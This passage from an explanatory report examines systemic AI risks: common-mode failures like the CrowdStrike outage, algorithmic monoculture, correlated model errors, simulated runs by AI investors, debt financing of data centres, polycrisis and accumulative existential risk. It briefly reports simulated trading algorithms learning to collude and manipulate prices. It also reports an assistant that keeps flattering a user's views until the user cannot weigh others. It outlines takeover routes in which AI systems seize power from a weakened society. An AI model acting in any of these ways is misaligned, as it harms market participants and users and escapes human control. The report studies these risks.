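If the ten firms were split evenly between two suppliers that fail independently, the chance of losing all ten would fall to 0.01 percent. But if both suppliers bought the same component, so that when one failed the other also failed 60 percent of the time, the chance would be 0.6 percent, not much better than the 1 percent with a single supplier.

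### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. A new detection rule used 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20, so on Windows computers it tried to read memory it should not have read and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed too, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

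Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

An airline and a hospital that had never dealt with each other stopped for the same reason, so this was a common-mode failure. Some organisations were disrupted for longer. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, while other airlines recovered sooner from the same update.

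AI played no part in the CrowdStrike outage, but a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to thousands of others could similarly be a single point of failure, a category the International AI Safety Report also uses. An AI fault could be harder to notice, because a faulty model might keep running and give slightly worse answers. The Federal Reserve applies the same reasoning to banking in *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. An attack on an important outside provider could affect many institutions, and the disruption would be worse where they had few substitutes.

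Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, argues that advanced AI has already turned banks' separate cyber risks into a correlated one. The main evidence is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model passed 83.1 percent of the tests in CyberGym, which measures how well a model can reproduce known software flaws. This is good evidence that AI can help attackers exploit flaws quickly. The number of banks an attacker could then reach depends on how much software the banks share, which CyberGym does not measure.

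### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Shared dependence can also do harm when nothing has broken. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as many farmers plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than the method it replaces. This can happen without the unexpected shock that people usually worry will make the algorithm fail for everyone.

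In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. Recruiters at different firms make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, with the same mistakes.

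An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Three applicants are worth 10, 6 and 2 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best applicant in last place 20 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 5 percent of the time. The table gives the value one firm can expect from its hire.

| | The other firm uses a recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 7.84 | 7.66 |
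| This firm uses the algorithm | 8.26 | 7.80 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and each expects 7.80. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have expected 7.84. Two independent recruiters both misjudge the best applicant only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), because one usually spots the person the other missed. The algorithm misjudges the best applicant 5 percent of the time, and then both firms miss that person.

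Like the four companies that skip safety tests, each firm does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off. Their total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, because both then miss the best applicant only 1 percent of the time. But the firm with the recruiter could gain by switching to the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each is better on average than the second choice. The second is that a firm that hires second does better when the firm before it ranks applicants less accurately. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, both firms gain from sharing an algorithm that errs less than 4 percent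 of the time.

The loss in the example is also small, about 0.5 percent of total value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit for such losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

However, total welfare does not show who bears the loss. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied whether shared algorithms lead every decision-maker to reject the same people. They compared how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. If two firms each wrongly reject 5 percent of applicants and their mistakes are independent, 0.25 percent of applicants are wrongly rejected by both. If the firms share an algorithm, both wrongly reject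 the same 5 percent, 20 times as many. In the experiments, sharing training data made this problem worse, but sharing a general-purpose model had mixed results.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Firms might avoid a monoculture by buying models from different companies, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the corresponding figures were 42 and 13 percent.

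Chance is a low standard for judging how often models agree when they are wrong, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even students who have never met often choose the same one. Comparing pairs of models is more revealing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

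Shared errors are a problem for developers who use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. The actual share was about 20 percent. Some of these applicants were a poor fit for the job, and perfectly accurate firms would all reject the same three-quarters of applicants, so the result does not show that the models treated a fifth of them unfairly.

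In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because those ranked at the top received many offers and could choose. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job if every firm used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely if the firms ranked applicants at random. A monoculture can therefore benefit some applicants while leaving others with no interviews.

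*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models made similar errors. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among people, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the models' correlations.

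Averaging several forecasts helps because independent errors partly cancel. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*]

With three people and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 0.68, so averaging cuts the error by about a third. With the three models and their mean correlation of 0.77, it comes to 0.92, a cut of only 8 percent. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total reduction above about 12 percent.

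The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Forecasters who all know everything relevant would also make nearly identical errors, since the same unforeseeable events would surprise them all. High correlation is therefore not in itself a sign of poor forecasting, but it means that a second model adds little protection against the first one's mistakes.

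### AI in financial markets

Financial markets are a hard test of these ideas because traders affect one another through prices. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2025 that AI could make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Their argument rests on AI's speed, its ability to process information and its reliance on common data, as Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues explain in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper.

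Suppose a bank is losing money, and each of its large depositors will withdraw once it estimates the losses at more than 10 percent of the bank's assets. If their estimates are spread evenly within three percentage points of the true figure, about 17 percent of them withdraw when losses are 8 percent, and half when losses are 10 percent. As losses grow, the central bank sees withdrawals increase and has time to act. If the depositors all use similar AI on the same data and the estimates are accurate, none withdraw at 9.9 percent and all withdraw at 10.1 percent. The shared estimate prevents needless withdrawals at 8 percent, but the central bank loses the warning that early withdrawals would have given it.

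In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who rely on a few similar models could all react to news in the same way at the same time (extracts quoted in Richter (2026), *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). A flaw in those models could affect many traders at once, and someone could mislead them all with one piece of false information. Barr also said AI agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

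Some experimental evidence supports the concern about similar models. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, Klement describes a study in which the finance professor Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share, varying its price, its recent performance and analysts' opinions. The more capable a model was, the less its valuations changed with the scenario. Klement infers that investors who use capable models will increasingly buy and sell the same shares, although AI does not yet direct a large part of the market.

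Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that simulated trading algorithms learned to collude and manipulate prices, which can make it harder for others to trade. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, has warned of the same danger but noted that research finds the likelihood small, according to American Banker's *Cook sees risk in gen AI manipulated financial trading*. Collusion does not require a shared supplier or model, so using a wider variety of models would not necessarily prevent it.

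### A simulated run on a fund

Anand and colleagues tested how AI investors would behave in a run on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, each with one share, and 30 of them must decide whether to withdraw now or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it must sell them quickly at a discount. The investors who stay bear that cost. If *W* investors withdraw, each investor who stays receives

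2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where *θ* measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. Each investor does better to stay if fewer than 20 others withdraw, and better to leave if more than 20 do.

Below *θ* = 0.5 everyone should withdraw, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, either outcome is possible in theory, depending on what the investors expect one another to do, as in a bank run.

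Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each agent estimates what each choice pays, usually takes the one with the higher estimate, and updates that estimate after seeing the result. The agents trained over 500,000 rounds and experimented less as they went on. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a written description of the choice. Each of the 30 investors was a separate session of the same model.

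| Situation | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* known, no default risk | All switch from leaving to staying at about 0.56 | Divided in the middle range |
| *θ* known, fund may default | Many leave even when *θ* is above 0.77 | Almost unchanged |
| Each agent has its own rough estimate of *θ* | Some leave and some stay; more leave than theory predicts | Close to what theory predicts |

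In the second situation, *θ* is the chance that the fund succeeds, and investors who stay get nothing if it fails. Their average return is the same as before, so the risk of default should not affect investors who care only about averages, but the Q-learning agents learned to leave. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and an agent has correctly learned that staying pays about 1.6 when nobody leaves. Each default cuts that estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row lower it to about 0.94, less than the certain payment of 1. The agent then starts withdrawing and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct its estimate. Researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

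A default hits every agent that stayed, so they all learn the same wrong lesson from it. Making defaults less severe helped. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 instead of nothing, the agents began staying at a *θ* about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only delayed the problem.

In the language-model sessions, identical models did not always behave identically, even though Anand and colleagues gave them the same instructions and turned the model's randomness setting to zero. The agents all made the same choice where one option was clearly better, but they disagreed in the middle range. There, tiny numerical differences between sessions led some agents to assume that everyone would choose the best joint outcome and others to assume that everyone would play safe.

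Private information led the language-model agents to reason in the same way about when to withdraw, but kept the Q-learning agents from all withdrawing at once, because their estimates differed. A regulator who counted only how many investors used the same model would miss both effects.

The experiment is far from a real market. It has one fund, no trading and only one language model, and it never mixes the two kinds of investor. The language model did not learn from earlier rounds. Its behaviour also depended on the wording of the task; fewer agents withdrew when Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund. The results show that the type of AI can affect whether a run happens, but they do not indicate how likely a run is.

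### Borrowing to build AI

Investors can crowd into the same trade without using AI. In the summer of 2026, AI hardware shares made up roughly 40 percent of the portfolios of Morgan Stanley's hedge-fund clients, as Hindustan Times reported in *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*. The funds shared this exposure to AI companies however they chose their investments. On 5 November, investors sold technology shares heavily, and about $2.5 trillion of market value disappeared in a day.

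The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report, published on 13 November, covers both AI used in markets and the money spent on building AI. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for it named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring. The autumn survey had 23 respondents, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*, and the Federal Reserve surveyed 20 in the spring, so the percentages correspond to 20 and 10 people. Their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated financing and a possible fall in AI companies' earnings. The survey shows that concern among financial professionals grew quickly, but because some of these concerns are about financing and earnings, the 87 percent figure does not measure how many fear what AI systems might do.

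Schroeder writes that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and similar infrastructure by October 2026, five times as much as in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up nearly a third of all debt issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier. Barr expected the seven largest AI companies to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. The maximum value of their other commitments, such as leases, energy contracts and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* adds that companies usually state these commitments without discounting future payments, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary debt.

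Large technology companies and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in smaller AI companies, which use the money to buy chips or rent computing power from the same investors. The large companies also guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller ones use as security for loans. Suppose a start-up borrows $100 million to buy chips, and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $60 million. Demand for AI then falls, the start-up defaults before repaying anything, and the chips sell for $30 million. The chip maker pays $30 million under its guarantee, and the lender loses $40 million. The guarantee reduces the lender's loss, but the chip maker has to pay it just when its own sales are falling.

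In this example, the fall in demand is a common cause that hits the start-up and the chip maker together, and the loan and the guarantee then pass losses on to others. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The Federal Reserve thought the largest technology companies might be able to absorb the losses and shield the rest of the financial system, but that their own exposure could be much larger than their balance sheets show.

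A fall in AI shares would not necessarily cause a financial crisis. Shareholders who have not borrowed lose money when prices fall, but they have no debts to default on. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the United States had a mild recession but no banking crisis. In 2008 the losses fell on banks and other lenders that had borrowed heavily. Barr was less concerned about direct losses from the AI boom because the debt behind it was still limited, and he described the largest banks' capital as a protection against losses spreading. He also said that the boom might continue.

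Barr worried more about investors who use borrowed money. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 million of AI shares, bought with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of loans, and its lenders limit its holdings to four times its own money. If prices fall 10 percent, its shares are worth $90 million and its own money has shrunk to $15 million. It may now hold only $60 million of shares, so it must sell a third of them. If many funds own the same shares, their sales push prices down further and force more sales. The Federal Reserve found that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest level since the data began in 2013, so forced selling was a more plausible route to a crisis than the fall in share prices alone.

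### Is a debt crisis a risk from advanced AI?

Such a crisis would be systemic by spread, and also by scale if it did enough damage to the wider economy. But almost nothing in the chain depends on what AI systems can do. Lenders would have faced much the same losses if companies had borrowed the same sums to build railways and the passengers had not come. Barr compared the boom with the telecommunications investment of the late 1990s, when companies laid fibre-optic cables that in some areas went unused for years.

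The best argument for including a debt crisis among the systemic risks from AI is that competition between AI developers may be driving the investment. A company that expects the winner of a race to take most of the market has reason to build data centres before it has enough customers, and to borrow if its rivals do. The risk would then be systemic by cause, because the same incentives would lead to both excessive debt and neglect of safety. The two risks would still be distinct. Slowing the race could reduce both, but stricter limits on hedge-fund borrowing would make a debt crisis less likely without making AI safer.

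Progress in AI also affects these risks differently. A debt crisis becomes more likely if AI earns less than investors expected, or earns it too late to repay the loans. AI-assisted cyberattacks and runs by AI investors become more serious as AI grows more capable and more people rely on it. Disappointing AI could therefore cause a financial crisis while posing little other danger. A central bank has reason to watch both kinds of risk, but a list of risks from advanced AI should include the debt only where the behaviour of AI systems makes the losses worse.

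If AI trading systems all sold AI companies' shares at once, they could turn an ordinary fall in prices into a crash. Investigators would then need to know how much of the selling came from similar systems. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators start collecting data on the types of AI that market participants use and how those systems were trained.

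## Harms that interact and accumulate

A fall in AI share prices, a wave of cyberattacks and a loss of office jobs would each do harm, and if they happened together, each could make the others worse. A government that had just rescued its banks, for example, would have less money to support people who had lost their jobs. Some researchers argue that harms from AI could build up in this way until they destroyed humanity's prospects, even if none was large enough to do so alone.

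### How crises become entangled

In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) define the term as crises in several worldwide systems that cause or worsen one another and leave humanity with much poorer prospects. They define a crisis as a sudden event, or series of events, that badly harms many people within a fairly short time. Crises that happen at the same time without affecting one another do not count. A polycrisis also differs from a systemic risk in that the harm is already happening, rather than only possible.

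In one model, a crisis begins when a sudden trigger strikes a system that slower stresses have weakened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, financial institutions traded opaque securities backed by overvalued housing and came to depend heavily on one another. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. A crisis in one system can then connect to a crisis in another in several ways.

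| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Common stress | An ageing population strains hospitals and also shrinks the workforce |
| Common trigger | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the sanctions that followed, set off crises in both energy and food |
| Domino effect | Governments spent heavily in response to Covid-19, which set off inflation |
| Feedback | A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, which makes the pandemic worse |

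Stresses and triggers shared by several systems can produce common-mode failures. Domino effects are cascades from one whole system to another. Lawrence and colleagues worry most about feedback. For instance, economic turmoil can bring nationalist leaders to power. If those leaders cut trade links, the economy gets worse, and they can blame foreigners. Governments may then be unable to solve either problem without first solving the other.

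At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the idea of a polycrisis as "just history happening". Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, points out that a list of recent troubles, including a European war, a pandemic, inflation and populism, would fit the early 1920s just as well. Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times* mentions the suspicion that the word is only a fancy way of saying a lot is going on. According to *Understanding polycrisis*, critics also argue that people may be seeing connections between events that are only weakly related.

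The Cascade Institute's *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* replies that the present situation is new, partly because a warming climate makes outbreaks of disease more likely. But the concept of polycrisis does not depend on novelty. Drezner notes that troop movements in the First World War helped to spread influenza, so those crises were causally connected and would count as entangled too. The term is useful where researchers can show that easing one crisis would ease another. The World Economic Forum's maps of global risks do not show this. Lawrence and colleagues explain that the maps, which draw on surveys of business leaders and experts, indicate which risks tend to appear together, not which risks cause others.

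Drezner's better objection is that one crisis can relieve another. China's long Covid lockdowns reduced demand for goods, which helped keep inflation elsewhere from getting worse. After Russia cut its energy exports to Europe, an unusually warm winter, probably linked to climate change, reduced the need for heating. Drezner argues that if polycrisis researchers are right that complex systems are unpredictable, they cannot simply assume that a crisis in one system will add to the stress on others.

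### When two harms cost more together

Suppose a cyberattack on a city's power supply would cause 2 units of harm on its own, and a flood of fake emergency messages would cause 3. If both happen, people ignore genuine instructions and repairs take longer, so the total is 9. The harm is non-additive, meaning that the total differs from the sum of the separate harms. Here the interaction adds 4 units.

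A city that assessed only the cyberattack would value preventing it at 2. If the fake messages are coming anyway, preventing the attack is worth 6, because the total loss falls from 9 to 3. If the attack is coming anyway, preventing the messages is worth 7. These two values add up to 13, which is more than the total loss of 9. As with Ord's risk factors, nobody can divide the total into separate shares.

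*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI-related failures might spread and what could stop them, distinguishes expected loss from the probability of catastrophe. Expected loss is the average loss over all outcomes, weighted by probability. The probability of catastrophe is the chance of one specified event, such as a loss above a certain size. Suppose each harm in the example has a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year, and a loss of 8 or more counts as a catastrophe.

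| | Expected loss in a year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction, harms independent | 0.50 | 0% |
| No interaction, harms always come together | 0.50 | 0% |
| Interaction, harms independent | 0.54 | 1% |
| Interaction, harms always come together | 0.90 | 10% |

Without interaction, the expected loss is the same whether or not the harms tend to coincide. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses add up even when harms are related, as long as analysts measure each loss with the other harms present. Analysts err when they take the values 2 and 3 from separate studies and assume they will not change. With interaction, a shared cause that always produces both harms together raises the expected loss by two-thirds but makes a catastrophe ten times as likely.

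Interactions can also reduce damage. Suppose the cyberattack prompts officials to set up a trusted warning service, which reduces the harm from the fake messages from 3 to 1. The total is then 3 instead of 5. But suppose the service works only nine times out of ten and otherwise spreads the fake messages itself, raising the total to 15. When both harms happen, the average total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2, which is still less than 5, but there is now a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that could not have happened without the interaction. Anyone who claims that interactions make harms worse should therefore specify whether they mean the average outcome or the extreme one.

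### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from many AI systems, and each affects only part of society at first, but they strengthen one another as they spread. Liu, Lauta and Maas described something similar in their "boring apocalypses", though in Kasirzadeh's version AI itself causes much of the weakening.

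The hypothesis challenges researchers' common practice of treating AI's social harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, as separate from existential risk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that his concerns are different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, social harms can be steps towards an existential catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on the distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leaves out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

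Harm can accumulate from AI responses that are each acceptable on their own. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it usually happens, but they cite evidence from social media that people whose expressions of moral outrage won approval expressed more outrage later.

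Thresholds explain how small harms could lead to a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh compares society to a glass under increasing pressure, which holds until it shatters. Society may partly recover from each disruption while becoming more fragile overall. Once it passes a threshold, a shock it could previously have absorbed sets off failures that feed one another. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the threshold to later research, so nobody can yet say how close society is to it.

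Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms in it.

| Harm | The situation by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate almost impossible |
| Insecurity | Hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens |
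| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs run separate financial systems |
| Rights infringement | AI systems routinely invade people's privacy and single some of them out unfairly |

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of propaganda have left people divided and distrustful, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications, which used to make minor errors, start to fail seriously in the unfamiliar conditions. Each country is too busy with its own emergency to help organise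 a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

The story shows how the harms could combine, but its trigger is too big for it to be a good test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but blacking out parts of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To isolate the effect of accumulation, one would have to imagine the same attack in a world without the five harms. If that world restored its power within weeks and avoided war, the earlier damage would account for the difference. The scenario also gives no detailed reason why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations to refine and validate the hypothesis.

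### Bales's three premises

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar argument into three premises: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm; these harms will interact, so that they do much more damage together than they would separately; and the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales claims only that each premise is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA examines ways a mission might fail without predicting that it will. But the conclusion needs all three premises. Suppose someone gives the premise about harms a probability of 90 percent, the premise about interaction 50 percent if the harms occur, and the premise about catastrophe 2 percent if they also interact. All three then have a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.9 percent. Being certain about the harms would raise this only to 1 percent, while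 doubling the 2 percent to 4 percent would raise it to 1.8 percent. With numbers like these, disagreement about the last premise matters most.

The argument also assumes that power will remain divided among many people and institutions in the coming decades. It assumes that change will be fast enough to cause harm but slow enough for people to follow, at least with AI tools, and that nobody will build an agent with unlimited ambitions, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. Bales makes these assumptions to rule out a sudden takeover and ask what might go wrong without one.

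Progress in 2026 has made the assumption about pace harder to defend. Two signs of this are the hurried patching of PHP after AI helped find flaws in it and Amodei's call for slower development.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing the time between important changes in AI capabilities with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If changes arrived every month and an adequate response took three months, the backlog would grow. They add that a mismatch does not prove that people have lost control, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or developers may delay a release. In the PHP case, people understood the problem and responded, though hurriedly and with some failures. That is closer to the world Bales describes than to one that changes too quickly for anyone to follow.

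If the pace did become too fast, the harms would probably be worse, but Bales's argument would apply less well, since a decisive event might come before the slower harms had time to combine. Bales notes that even a short period in which its assumptions hold could matter, because people would still have to get through it safely.

The premise about harms has the best support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth and power, and the premise holds even if only several of these are real harms. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he called AI's cyber abilities rudimentary, but Claude Mythos Preview's CyberGym results have since strengthened that part of the case. Other parts are less certain. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results by then, and that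 new kinds of work might replace the jobs AI takes.

For the premise about interaction, Bales relies mainly on one mechanism. Some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others, and this could happen in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality create resentment and a group of frustrated would-be leaders, which can lead to unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the British health system had little spare capacity for anything else.
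- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

The mechanism is plausible, but Bales deliberately sets aside interactions that would reduce harm. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and governments might use AI to become more effective. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of how things could go badly, but it means Bales shows how interactions could multiply the damage without showing that they would do so on balance. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether places that have suffered one of these harms cope worse with the next than similar places that have not.

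Bales describes three routes from interacting harms to existential catastrophe. In one, a few people, companies or states gain extreme power and use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. In another, people hand so many decisions to AI that nobody can steer society any longer, an outcome close to gradual disempowerment. In the third, AI systems seize power from a society too disorganised to stop them, which takes less ability and ambition than it would today.

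The interaction premise describes weakened states, but the route through concentrated power requires strong ones, which creates some tension. Bales answers that AI could weaken some states while strengthening others, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become a powerful dictatorship. A bigger difficulty is that all three routes require the bad outcome to last. Bales calls the routes speculative and does not estimate how likely any of them is.

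### Recovery and thresholds

Societies have often recovered from terrible events. The 1918 influenza pandemic and two world wars killed tens of millions of people, and none of them ended civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation is not yet an existential one. It becomes existential only if humans die out, if civilisation permanently loses the capacity to rebuild, or if people permanently lose meaningful influence over their future. They write the total probability as

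P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* is an existential outcome, *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome after such a catastrophe. Suppose P(*C*) is 10 percent, *Q* is 95 percent, and the chance of an existential outcome without any such catastrophe is 0.2 percent. P(*E*) is then 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.002, or 0.7 percent. Evidence that blackouts, riots and market crashes would worsen one another is a reason to raise P(*C*), but it gives little information about *Q*.

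Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more tightly connected than past civilisations were. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a crisis can spread around the world. But most economies also recovered, and the same connections helped to deliver vaccines. A better reply is that a global collapse would leave no intact neighbours to trade with the survivors, send help or take in refugees. *Q* would be lower still if the harms had already worn down the institutions that organise repairs.

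The strongest reply is that the danger may be lasting harm rather than collapse. Lawrence and colleagues point out that a crisis ends when a system settles into a stable state, which may be a terrible one. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries because they were stable. A dictatorship that used AI to detect every conspiracy might be similarly stable, and its subjects could not rely on things returning to normal.

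But most states eventually abolished slavery and the great colonial empires broke up, so these cases are evidence only that harmful systems can last a long time. Anyone claiming that an AI-supported regime would be permanent would have to explain why none of the things that ended earlier regimes, such as revolts, foreign rivals or rulers' need for workers and soldiers, could end this one.

Evidence of a threshold could appear before anyone crossed it. Suppose a certain share of the disruption from a shock remains after each week.

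| Share remaining after each week | Weeks until less than a tenth of the disruption is left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 105% | Never, because the disruption grows |

In this simple model the threshold is at 100 percent, and recovery becomes much slower as society approaches it. If outages of similar size took four weeks to repair one year and eleven the next, that would be a warning, especially if public trust in information and spare hospital capacity were also taking longer to recover. A steady increase in the number of outages would be weaker evidence, because society might be recovering from each one as quickly as before. Some shocks are large enough to push a society past a threshold without warning.

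Once a threshold is crossed, removing the original cause no longer undoes the harm. If officials shut down a disinformation campaign and trust returns within a few months, society was probably still below the threshold. If trust stays low for years, something else may now be keeping it low, such as political parties that benefit from the division.

Researchers would also need to show that AI was responsible. Li and colleagues note that when someone becomes isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. AI's effects on whole countries are also hard to identify, because AI use is growing alongside many other changes. Comparing regions that adopted AI at different times would help, particularly if they later suffered similar shocks. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector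 and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. These bodies could make such comparisons.

Even clear evidence of a threshold would not show that the damage was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to recover by a certain date is not the same as being unable to recover. To show that recovery was impossible, one would have to identify what people had lost, such as technical knowledge or control over the army, and explain why they could not regain it. By the time that evidence was complete, it would be too late to act, so a monitoring body would have to treat slowing recovery as a reason to intervene while the cause was still uncertain.

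## Gradual loss of human influence

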